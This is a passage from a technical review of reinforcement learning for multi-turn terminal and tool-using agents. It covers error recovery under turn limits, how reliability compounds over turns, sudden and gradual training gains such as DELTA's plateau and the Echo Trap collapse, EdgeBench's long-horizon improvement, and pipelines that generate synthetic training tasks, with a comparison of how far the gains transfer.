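With the full turn limit, ordinary GRPO gained between 4 and 13 points. With a quarter of that limit, the gain disappeared or became a loss, which exceeded 11 points for Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder-MT. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be finished in so few turns, but every DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL task can in principle be solved with the first submission, so impossible tasks don't explain the results on those two benchmarks.

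The prompt told the agents how many turns they had, but ordinary training had always used the full limit, and an agent that always gets ten submissions gains little from making the first one good. Agents that sometimes trained with few turns kept their lead when turns were limited and did no worse when they had many, which supports this explanation. The weakness therefore comes from the training conditions and is not an inevitable result of learning from feedback.

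Zhu and colleagues then tested whether training improved the agents' individual actions. They collected situations from attempts by the base and trained models, and sampled 16 next actions from each model in each situation. They scored FrozenLake moves by their exact value, which they could compute, and DeepCoder-MT actions by the share of tests that the next program passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 per cent of DeepCoder-MT situations, and its actions were no better on average than the base model's.

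After an error, the result reversed, and the trained model chose the better action in 65.7 per cent of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3 per cent in DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from the same errors to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6 per cent for the base model, and 38.5 per cent in DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model.

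These errors were artificial. In FrozenLake, a random move took the agent further from its goal, and in DeepCoder-MT a small language model damaged the program. An agent's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice, because they come from the same misunderstanding it has to correct. A smaller test on BFCL used real errors. Starting from 191 attempts that had just produced a faulty tool call, the trained model again did better, fixing the call on its next action in 41.4 per cent of cases (about 79), compared with 27.2 per cent (about 52) for the base model.

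The scoring in DeepCoder-MT may also undervalue the trained model's ordinary actions. A program that fails most tests but reveals the input format can be a sensible second turn, yet it would score badly. FrozenLake doesn't have this problem because its exact values account for the rest of the attempt. The 8B model in *RLEF* had shown a similar pattern, improving at repairs but not at writing independent programs.

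### How improbable the trained agent's attempts were

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the trained agent had moved from its base model on Terminal-Bench, by computing the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each command. The average was 12.20 for the trained agent's commands and 10.25 for the base agent's. The difference of 1.95 means that, under the base model, the trained agent's typical command was about seven times less probable than the base agent's. The two distributions still overlapped heavily, so most of the trained agent's commands were ones the base model might also have typed.

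Whole attempts differed far more in probability between the two models. For each successful attempt, the researchers summed the natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability, including its reasoning, under the trained model and under the base model. The total was about 228 for the trained agent's attempts and 26 for the base agent's. A total of 228 means the exact text of the attempt was about 10⁹⁹ times more probable after training.

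The base model was not necessarily 10⁹⁹ times less likely to solve the task, because that ratio applies to one exact wording, and a model's chance of success is the sum over every wording that works. Small changes of style also add up over a long attempt. If training raised the log-probability of each token by only 0.02, the total for an attempt of 11,400 tokens would rise by 228. Zhu and colleagues compared attempts of similar length and still found a difference of 186, which rules out length as the main cause but not style. The figure of 26 for the base agent's own successes is positive, so training made them more probable, as it would if it mainly amplified existing behaviour.

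The same caution applies to an argument on the other side. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that their tokens were, on average, fairly probable. They took this as evidence that the base model already contained the reasoning. However, they used two problems, and small differences per token can add up to a large difference in the probability of a whole answer. Counts of solved tasks are better evidence than likelihoods for either side.

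### How reliability compounds over turns

A short calculation shows how both camps could be right about their own tasks. Suppose a task requires every turn to go right and the turns are independent. An agent that gets each turn right with probability r then completes an n-turn task with probability rⁿ. Suppose training raises r from 70 to 95 per cent.

| Turns needed | One attempt, before | At least one success in 64, before | One attempt, after |
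|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | Nearly 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 84% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 5% | 36% |

On five-turn tasks, the untrained agent solves almost everything within 64 attempts, so training appears only to make it more reliable. Of a hundred 20-turn tasks, the untrained agent would solve about five within 64 attempts, and the trained agent would solve almost all. A researcher would report a large expansion of the capability boundary, although the improvement per turn is the same in both cases.

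Recovery from errors can produce the improvement even if first choices get no better. Suppose the trained agent still gets 70 per cent of its steps right the first time, but repairs five out of six mistakes with one extra turn each. Its reliability per step is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.95, and its success rate over 20 steps is again 36 per cent. Successful attempts take about 25 turns on average. If the limit is exactly 20 turns, every step must be right the first time, and the success rate falls back to 0.08 per cent. This invented agent shows the main features that Zhu and colleagues observed: ordinary actions no better than before, better actions after errors, and an advantage that disappears when turns run short.

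The calculation fits the results of Zhai and colleagues less well. Two searches that each succeed 70 per cent of the time give a success rate of 49 per cent, and an agent with that rate would almost never fail 64 times in a row. A long chain of fairly reliable steps therefore does not explain why the base model failed to solve the five questions.

Errors can also compound without an environment, because a mathematical argument in a single answer has many steps and any of them can fail. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested still solved most of these problems within a few hundred attempts. Their success rates per attempt were therefore often around 1 per cent or higher, and errors had compounded less than in the 20-turn example. An environment mainly makes longer tasks possible and shows the agent some of its mistakes while it can still fix them.

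Real turns also depend on each other and vary in difficulty. An agent may handle 19 steps easily and fail at the one that needs a command option it doesn't know. Raising its reliability on the other 19 would not help it solve the task.

At a success rate of 0.08 per cent on 20-turn tasks, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.3 per cent chance of containing a success, so GRPO would learn almost nothing from training on these tasks directly. On five-turn tasks, about 95 per cent of groups would contain a success. If the boundary moves on long tasks, it is probably because the agent became more reliable on shorter ones and carried this over.

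### Elicitation or acquisition

Whether an agent that goes from 0.08 to 36 per cent has gained a new capability depends partly on how "new capability" is defined, but answering yes leads to different expectations than answering no.

Training may elicit what the model already had. On this view, the untrained agent could perform each of the 20 steps, and training made it more likely to perform them all in a row. Zhai and colleagues describe their mechanism this way, as a shift of probability within the base model's existing strategies, though they call the result an expansion. In that case, methods that use fewer resources than training should recover much of the gain. If a harness could check each step and let the untrained agent try it up to three times, reliability per step would rise to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 per cent, and the agent would complete 58 per cent of the 20-step tasks with no change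 to its weights. But the harness needs a dependable check at every step, which a terminal seldom provides.

The other answer is that this standard makes new capability impossible by definition. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of producing any solution before training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce the correct reasoning. Zhai and colleagues formally define the capability boundary as what a model can solve with unlimited attempts. Under unrestricted sampling, that already includes every task for which a correct sequence of tokens exists, so training could not expand it. Yue and Zhu both used sampling settings that exclude improbable tokens. These settings do reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, but the boundary then depends on the settings.

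A usable definition therefore has to state a number of attempts that someone could actually make. An agent with a success rate of 0.08 per cent needs about 870 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the machine, and a verifier must then pick out the one that worked. On a live server, a bad command can delete the only copy of a file, so for someone who wants the orders script fixed there, the trained agent can sometimes do the job and the untrained one can't.

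*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a position between these. It distinguishes amplifying rare but reachable behaviour from "barrier-crossing discovery", in which the process that generates the behaviour changes. It argues that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but attributes them to the whole system, in which rewards are combined with search, interaction or new information. On this view, a terminal could matter more than the learning algorithm, because it can supply information that the model never had.

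Qu argues that to tell whether feedback produces new capability, one must first measure how often the base model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can perform each component skill on its own. If it does both, training amplifies what the model can already do. If it has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, the obstacle is composition, or combining the skills. If some skills are missing, the model has to acquire them, and reward alone gives it little to learn from. The 20-turn agent is a case of composition. Qu's experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks show that treating composition as merely a change in how often the model succeeds understates the difficulty. Models that performed every component reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution during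 training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the components was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

Neither study of agents tested component skills separately before training, so their results don't show whether the newly solved tasks needed a skill that the base model lacked. DELTA provides somewhat stronger evidence because the base model failed its tasks in all 128 attempts, but a model with a success rate of about 2 per cent could still fail 128 times in a row. Testing for a single fact or technique would show more directly whether the model had learned something new. For example, an agent might learn an unfamiliar command option from manual pages during training. If the base model never produces that option when asked for it directly, and the trained model does so without opening the manual, then it has learned something from the terminal that resampling the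 base model would not have found.

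## Training curves and whether the gains are sudden

An ability can seem to arrive suddenly or gradually in the same training run, depending on the training curve's axis, the measure of success, and what people expected beforehand.

Whether a gain looks sudden depends on what the horizontal axis measures, such as training steps, computing time, or the hours an agent spends on one task, and on the axis's scale. If a model's success rate after C hours of computing is C/(C + 100), the curve on an ordinary axis rises fastest at the start and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at first and steepest at 100 hours. A reader of the second graph might conclude that the model suddenly began to improve faster around 100 hours, although its progress per hour had by then fallen to a quarter of its initial rate.

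A workable definition is that a gain is sudden if most of it falls within a small part of a stated axis, on a stated measure, and a curve fitted to the earlier points would not have predicted it. The definition includes prediction because unpredicted jumps cause the most trouble for anyone planning ahead. The measure can be complete success, partial credit, or an average over hundreds of tasks.

### DELTA: a long plateau, then near-perfect success

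*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest sudden gain. It introduces DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems grouped into families. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. One type of machine part removes the front colour and routes the robot based on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. The team invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have learned either before the experiment.

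In the HAS family of puzzles, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate is below about 0.02 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The team then trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each.

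| Reward | Attempts that passed every test |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Below 0.01%; the reward itself levelled off after about 100 steps |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then an abrupt rise to nearly 100% |

The all-or-nothing reward failed because GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group fails, which is a common problem. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but it can also reward a bad strategy. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test that calls for rejection. Partial credit was still useful as a warm-up. With 768 attempts per step, even a success rate of 0.01 per cent would produce a complete solution about once every 13 steps, which the all-or-nothing reward can then reinforce.

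Sun and colleagues call the result grokking. The term originally described models that memorise a small training set and only much later start to succeed on new examples. In DELTA, success on the training puzzles was itself near zero at first, so the learning curves look similar but may have different causes.

The jump also occurred when the team trained Nemotron-14B on HAS and when they trained Qwen3-4B on REGEX, another Manufactoria family. In the REGEX run, success collapsed when training continued. The jump occurred again on BouncingSim, where the model writes a program that calculates where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The base model already solved some of these problems, so the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success stayed near zero until about step 200 and then rose suddenly to about 70 per cent.

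The recipe failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off while complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on other families could replace the warm-up, but only if they were similar enough to the target family. After some basic puzzles, training on REGEX led to near-complete mastery of HAS, because both involve detecting patterns in the tape. Training on COMPR, a family of about the same difficulty that treats the tape as a number, left success on HAS low.

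In all these runs, the model wrote a whole program and received no response before the score, so abrupt gains don't need a reactive environment. In another variant, the harness added the failed tests to the text after a wrong program and let the model continue once. The jump came sooner than in a comparison run without this feedback. Both runs reused earlier successful attempts. But training became less stable with feedback, and the model often kept its wrong program anyway. One extra turn is a weak test of what a terminal can do, but the result suggests that feedback can change when a jump happens without causing it.

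To test transfer on BouncingSim, the team trained the model on basic problems from six families. It then solved 70 to 85 per cent of new basic problems, 50 to 75 per cent of easy ones, 15 to 50 per cent of medium ones and less than 10 per cent of hard ones. It also solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none before training. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly. The model had learned procedures it could adjust and combine, but it did not find new ones when a problem needed them.

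### Why rare successes produce a plateau

A very simple calculation reproduces the shape of the DELTA curve. Suppose a model chooses a strategy that works with probability p and one that fails otherwise. Basic policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded choices more likely, changes the log-odds of the working strategy at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). The success rate then changes as

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²

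where η sets the speed of learning. While p is small, halving it makes learning four times slower. The next table gives the time needed for each part of the climb, in units of 1/η.

| Change in success rate | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 50% | 108 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 |

Almost nine-tenths of the training time passes before the success rate reaches 1 per cent, although the learning rule never changes. GRPO behaves similarly while successes are rare, because the share of groups that contain any success is roughly proportional to the success rate. The model occasionally used the working strategy from the beginning, so the jump is not evidence that training discovered a new one. Anyone who sampled enough attempts to distinguish a 0.1 per cent success rate from zero could predict the jump.

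Real training sets mix easy and hard problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed when progress on easy problems carries over to harder ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their theory, a problem consists of a starting state and a list of L operations, which a small transformer must apply in the right order. The transformer can already apply a single operation almost perfectly, but must learn to find the right one at each step. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

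For problems of length L, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the probability of taking the right step minus that of taking an unrelated wrong one. At Δ = 0.8, the signal from 15-step problems is about 9 times weaker than from 5-step problems, and from 35-step problems it is about 800 times weaker. The real gap is larger, because a longer list offers more operations to confuse and so lowers Δ. Short problems therefore do most of the teaching at first. But as the model masters them, Δ approaches 1 for the short problems and the factor (1 − Δ) shrinks their signal too. If the next problems are much longer, the short ones have almost nothing left to teach by the time the long ones become learnable.

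The theorems express this in terms of R, the ratio between the length of one difficulty level and the next. A level becomes visible when the success rate reaches 1 per cent, and the model has mastered it at 99 per cent. Let d be the number of possible states, L_max the length of the longest problem and η the step size. The easiest problems have length C, a constant set by the strength of the one-step skill. The results below ignore logarithmic factors.

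| Stage | Large gaps between levels | Moderate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| From mastering one level to seeing progress on the next | About (L_max/η) × d^(C − 1) | At most about (L_max/η) × d^((1 − C/(C + R))C − 1) |
| From visible progress to mastery of a level of length L | At most about (L_max/η) × L | At most about (L_max/η) × L |

With C = 10 and each level twice as long as the last, the exponent of d falls from 9 to about 0.67. "Large" means that R grows without limit as d does, so the theorem doesn't give a particular ratio at which plateaus begin. The gaps determine how long progress takes to become visible, and in both cases the rise is quick after that.

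The team tested the prediction on multiplication, where longer numbers make harder problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers, but passed 90 per cent within 100 steps when trained on three or four digits. In mixtures with small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, the score for each length rose sharply soon after the score for the previous length. In mixtures with large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, the score for the next length had a long plateau, and the score for the longest numbers stayed at zero until training ended. These experiments therefore support the predicted delay better than the predicted jump.

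The theory varies only problem length and keeps the one-step skill fixed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems in practice may also need rarer skills, and that they can't yet analyse planning or search. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning can get past the initial plateau because it corrects every step. An environment that verified each action might help in the same way, but terminal output seldom verifies each action.

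### Smooth averages and predictable ceilings

Large training runs on mathematics look quite different. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. They describe the success rate R on held-out problems, after an amount of computing C, by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

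R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = 1, the formula gives the curve from the start of this section.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest, so the gain in the second half was not sudden by the definition given earlier. The level at which the curve flattens also depends on the training method. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised that level from 0.52 to 0.61, so a plateau may reflect a fault in the training setup rather than the limit of what the model can learn.

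Two features of the fit would hide a plateau like DELTA's. First, Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where an initial plateau would appear, because the early points make the fits less stable. Second, each point is an average over 1,000 varied problems. If each problem jumped from failure to success at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. The puzzles in HAS, by contrast, all depend on much the same trick, so a model that finds it can solve all of them at about the same time. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately, because easier ones can mask jumps in an average.

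*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before the performance curve flattens, which makes its ceiling hard to estimate. Some researchers therefore use a simpler rule that has performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both the curve with a ceiling and the logarithmic rule fitted the observed data well, and both predicted mathematics performance reliably at up to twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning varied more because training on those tasks was noisier.

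All of this evidence comes from single-turn training. Terminal training often starts past the initial plateau, because developers choose tasks that some model can already solve. In the ECHO experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model solved about a third of held-out tasks before training. At that rate, nearly every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. The average success rate should therefore rise gradually, even if the model learns some individual tasks abruptly.

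### When the scoring makes the jump

A similar dispute concerns language models of different sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes *emergent abilities* as abilities that small models lack and that appear once size or training compute passes some threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of measure (summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2025). If the probability of getting each piece of an answer right rises steadily, a score that counts only perfect answers can stay near zero and then rise sharply. When they plotted the same results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They allowed that some jumps might still be real.

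The same effect can appear in agent training. If an agent's reliability per turn rises in five equal steps from 70 to 95 per cent, about two-thirds of the resulting gain in success rate on a 20-turn task comes in the last step. A record of only finished tasks would therefore show a late jump, even though reliability per turn had improved steadily.

A continuous measure doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability that a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which measures the error in all the predicted probabilities. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the debate is also about whether a measure corresponds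 to mastery of the task. A program that passes nine tests out of ten has still failed someone who needs a working factory, so a smooth rise in partial credit may hide the change from failure to success.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for DELTA. In their examples, a researcher scores a finished model, so using a different score changes only the graph. In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, so it changes what the model learns. With the all-or-nothing reward alone, the model made no progress, so that run and the successful one differed in what the model learned, whichever score is graphed.

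Training on the share of tests passed also failed to produce success. That share rose steadily but then levelled off, while complete solutions remained below 0.01 per cent. If the jump were only an effect of scoring, this training should eventually have produced complete solutions. A closer test would track the probability that the model gives to known correct programs during the 450-step plateau. A smooth rise would show that the model was improving before its success rate measurably rose.

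### Sudden losses

Training can also destroy an ability abruptly. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games and online shopping, with at most five turns per attempt. In several of the games, success rose and then collapsed. The models began with varied reasoning but ended up repeating a few fixed phrases, a failure the team calls the "Echo Trap".

Some of these collapses were preceded by a warning sign. In PPO training on FrozenLake, a game of crossing ice, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task fell sharply at about step 40. The average reward didn't collapse until about step 90, when the training updates also became unusually large. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so there was no useful warning. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented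 the collapse in FrozenLake, and training on the top three-quarters delayed it from about step 100 to step 140.

The Echo Trap, which Wang and colleagues present as a problem of multi-turn training, can occur without multiple turns. Training also collapsed on Bandit, a single-turn choice between options with uncertain rewards. More turns may still make collapse more likely.

Sometimes a model's score collapses but its ability survives. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-turn questions from BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark. After GRPO, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 3.5 per cent to zero, and that of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 12.5 to 1.5 per cent. The models had begun to misuse the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call and the end of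 a turn. Eventually, they often opened a call and immediately ended the turn.

The team then tested the collapsed Qwen2.5 model on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. In the call format used during training, the model scored zero, compared with 31.6 per cent before GRPO. In a different format, it scored 24.75 per cent, compared with 26.0 before. The model had therefore kept most of its ability to make simple tool calls, but a few misplaced tokens made its calls fail in the training format. (It scored zero on the multi-turn questions in both formats, so the test provides no evidence about longer tasks.) A sudden gain could be equally shallow if training fixes a formatting error that had made every attempt fail.

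Demonstrations sometimes helped. Fine-tuning on BFCL demonstrations before GRPO raised the Qwen2.5 model's score to 17.25 per cent, but the Qwen3 model still collapsed to zero. Alternating GRPO with supervised training on failed tasks worked for both models, which scored 20.0 and 23.25 per cent. However, the alternating training made the Qwen2.5 model depend more on the training format. In the unfamiliar format on ACEBench, it scored only 8.75 per cent, far below the collapsed model.

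### Improvement over hours of interaction

Agents can also improve during a single long attempt, with no change to their weights. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures this on 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and games, each with at least 12 hours of working time. An agent can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a separate judge, which returns a score or other feedback. The team ran each of five models three times on every task, for 12 hours per run.

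Each model's best score so far, averaged over all the tasks, followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Khatri and colleagues fitted the same form of curve to training. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average score over the remaining time to within one point. On an ordinary time axis, progress mostly slowed down. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve.

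Progress on individual tasks was much less regular than the average, with some scores improving steadily and others showing long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs or setbacks. When one agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after feedback on the separate parts of its work had shown which was weakest. The score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0 in that hour. The smooth average therefore gives little guidance on when an agent will make progress on a particular task.

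*EdgeBench* explains the average curve with a model in which solving one part of a task makes the connected parts easier to solve. Progress is slow when little is solved, fastest in the middle and slow again when little remains. The model is plausible, but the data barely distinguish it from alternatives. Its curve missed the observed averages by 0.39 points on a typical measure of error, compared with about 0.40 for three other S-shaped curves. A close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging removes most of the irregularities.

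A best-so-far score also rises through luck alone if an agent keeps trying. To measure this effect, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run, which kept its files and feedback history, averaged 43.0 points. The best of six two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1. The 6.9-point difference shows that the agent was using what it had learned from the environment.

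## Terminal training at scale and how far the gains transfer

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks, which is enough to test an agent but far too few to train one. Reinforcement learning uses thousands of tasks, and each needs its own files, instructions and tests. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so research teams now have language models write them.

### How a pipeline makes a task

In Gandhi and colleagues' pipeline, a language model writes each task's description, container and tests, and o3 then tries to solve the task. The prompt for each description combines a random category, complexity level and scenario, such as an engineer searching logs, so that the tasks vary. If the container fails the tests for its starting state, the language model receives the error output and tries again, for up to three rounds.

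*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete sample task produced by a similar pipeline. The task began as a Stack Overflow question about turning a date into a Java calendar object. Claude Opus 4.6 expanded the question into a small project, with a file of ten dated events and a program that should count the events in each month and write five totals to a report. The program has two planted bugs. It expects the wrong date format, so it crashes at once. It also fails to account for Java numbering January as month 0, so after the agent fixes the crash, the program runs without an error but puts every event one month too early. To find the second bug, the agent has to notice that the report contains a month 00.

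The pipeline accepts a task only if all its tests fail in the untouched container and all pass after a reference solution has run. The five tests printed in the paper check that the report has five lines in the right format, no month 00, three events in April and ten events in total.

### What a solvability filter excludes

Gandhi and colleagues discard a task if o3 fails all 16 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also many that are only hard. If o3 has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is a 44 per cent chance that the task will be discarded. The surviving tasks are mostly easy for o3, which solved about half of them in all 16 attempts.

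Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this filter limits the tasks to those an existing model can solve, though the student could still learn to reliably solve a task that o3 solved only once. The filter is also more likely to keep tasks with weak tests, because o3 can more easily pass a test that accepts wrong answers.

A reference solution is another way to show that a task is possible. The model that plants a bug knows how to fix it, even if no model could find the bug from the instructions alone. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, use this to make existing tasks harder. They define the difficulty of a solution with L steps as

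D = Σ [−log p(scenario) − log p(skill | scenario)]

where the sum covers the steps and each p measures how common the scenario or skill is in the world at large. A task therefore becomes harder if it has more steps, a rarer scenario or a rarer skill. In the orders task, the first kind of change might add a currency conversion before the average. A group of language model agents makes one such change per generation, and the reference solution must still pass the tests.

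The success rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview fell to zero within 15 generations under the two settings that made the largest changes. The resulting tasks could in principle teach something that no current model can do, but a task that no model solves may be either hard or broken, and in both cases it gives GRPO no training signal. Training therefore starts with the earliest generation and moves on from a task only when more than six of eight attempts succeed.

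*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses no solvability filter. Its 13,565 tasks combine nine properties, including the domain, the number of commands needed and the type of test. During training, the trainer dropped about 40 per cent of the groups of attempts because they contained no success. Skipping the filter avoids the ceiling but uses computation on tasks that may be impossible.

Ivison and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B generate, check and repair about 3,100 tasks for its own training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of version 2.0, rose from 20.5 to 27.3 per cent. They suggest that building a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. No stronger model supplied the tasks or the answers, so the gain can't have come from copying one.

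### Six recipes compared

The two remaining recipes use generated tasks mainly to collect demonstrations. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate tasks without source material. They give a language model a description of a domain, followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a request that a user might make. MiniMax models then supply 11,255 demonstrations.

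In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from agent skills, which are packages of instructions that people write and share for agents. They filter 10,000 skills down to 1,000, combine some of them, and match them with invented users to produce 5,723 tasks. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives guidance drawn from the skill, but the student's training data omits it. Ortega and colleagues had warned about demonstrations like these, in which the expert acts on information missing from the record. The student still performed well, so any harm did not prevent learning.

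The table gives success rates in per cent before and after training. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Tasks | Starting model | Method | Held-out tasks of the same kind | Terminal-Bench (version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,255 | Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 (2.0) |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,255 | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 10.7 → 53.3 | 2.2 → 3.4 (2.0) |
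| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,255 | Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | PPO | 42.6 → 59.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 (2.0) |
| Shen and colleagues | 560 of 4,567 | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | – | 7.8 → 17.8 (1.0); 3.1 → 10.7 (2.0) |
| Peng and colleagues | 11,255 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SFT | – | 12.2 → 29.1 (1.0); 4.5 → 18.5 (2.0) |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13,565 | Qwen3.5-9B | DPPO, a variant of GRPO | – | 21.0 → 33.0 (2.0); 20.5 → 29.6 (2.1) |
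| Cheng and colleagues | 5,723 | 32B model | SFT | – | 31.5 after training (2.0) |
| Fan and colleagues | 500 seed tasks, made harder | Qwen3.6-27B | GRPO | – | Gain of 14.4 points (2.1) |
| Fan and colleagues | 500 seed tasks, made harder | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GRPO | – | Gain of 18.0 points (2.1) |

The rows are not a ranking of the recipes, because the harness and time limits also affect the scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 0.9 per cent in Ivison and colleagues' tests and 3.1 per cent in Shen and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues retested Nemotron-Terminal-32B, an earlier model, with the standard time limits. It scored 21.4 per cent, well below its published score of about 27 per cent. They found that other people's tests came close to the published score when agents had 16 times as long.

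The recipes based on demonstrations also test a different claim, that a stronger teacher can expand what a student solves, as Yue and colleagues had already found. Peng and colleagues' 32B model solved more of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one attempt (18.5 per cent) than its base model solved in four (9.0 per cent). This suggests that training made new tasks solvable, though four attempts are far too few to establish the limit of what the base model can solve. Cheng and colleagues' model still scores below its teacher, which reaches 39.6 per cent in the results that Ivison and colleagues collected.

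### The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on tasks from the pipeline that produced its training data, but only 1.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The GRPO baseline in the ECHO experiments shows the same pattern, with gains of about 21 points and one point, respectively.

Percentage points can exaggerate the gap, because the same improvement produces fewer extra successes on harder tasks. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are a fairer measure. Training multiplied Qwen2.5-7B's odds by 9.5 on the familiar tasks and by 1.6 on Terminal-Bench, so a large gap remains. But for the Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained on demonstrations, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.9 on the familiar tasks and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. These factors are imprecise because successes on Terminal-Bench were rare (3.4 per cent of 445 attempts is only 15). Even so, the size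 of the gain on familiar tasks doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain elsewhere.

Gandhi and colleagues examined the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that their best model never solved in five attempts. On 30 of them it got stuck repeating the same commands, and on 20 it ran out of turns, with 11 tasks in both groups. On the other 38 it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in fields such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics, where it lacked the knowledge it needed. Their training tasks were mostly file operations and log management, which would not have taught it those subjects.

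Training also limited each attempt to 16 turns, while the test allowed 64, so the model had no practice with long tasks. In successful attempts, an average of 49 per cent of the commands after the first error were distinct, compared with 18 per cent in failed attempts with loops.

But the training tasks weren't the main obstacle to transfer. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,492 of the same tasks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5 to 28.4 per cent, whereas the older 7B model had gained about one point from the same collection. The training recipe had also changed, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt and a longer context, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the stronger starting model.

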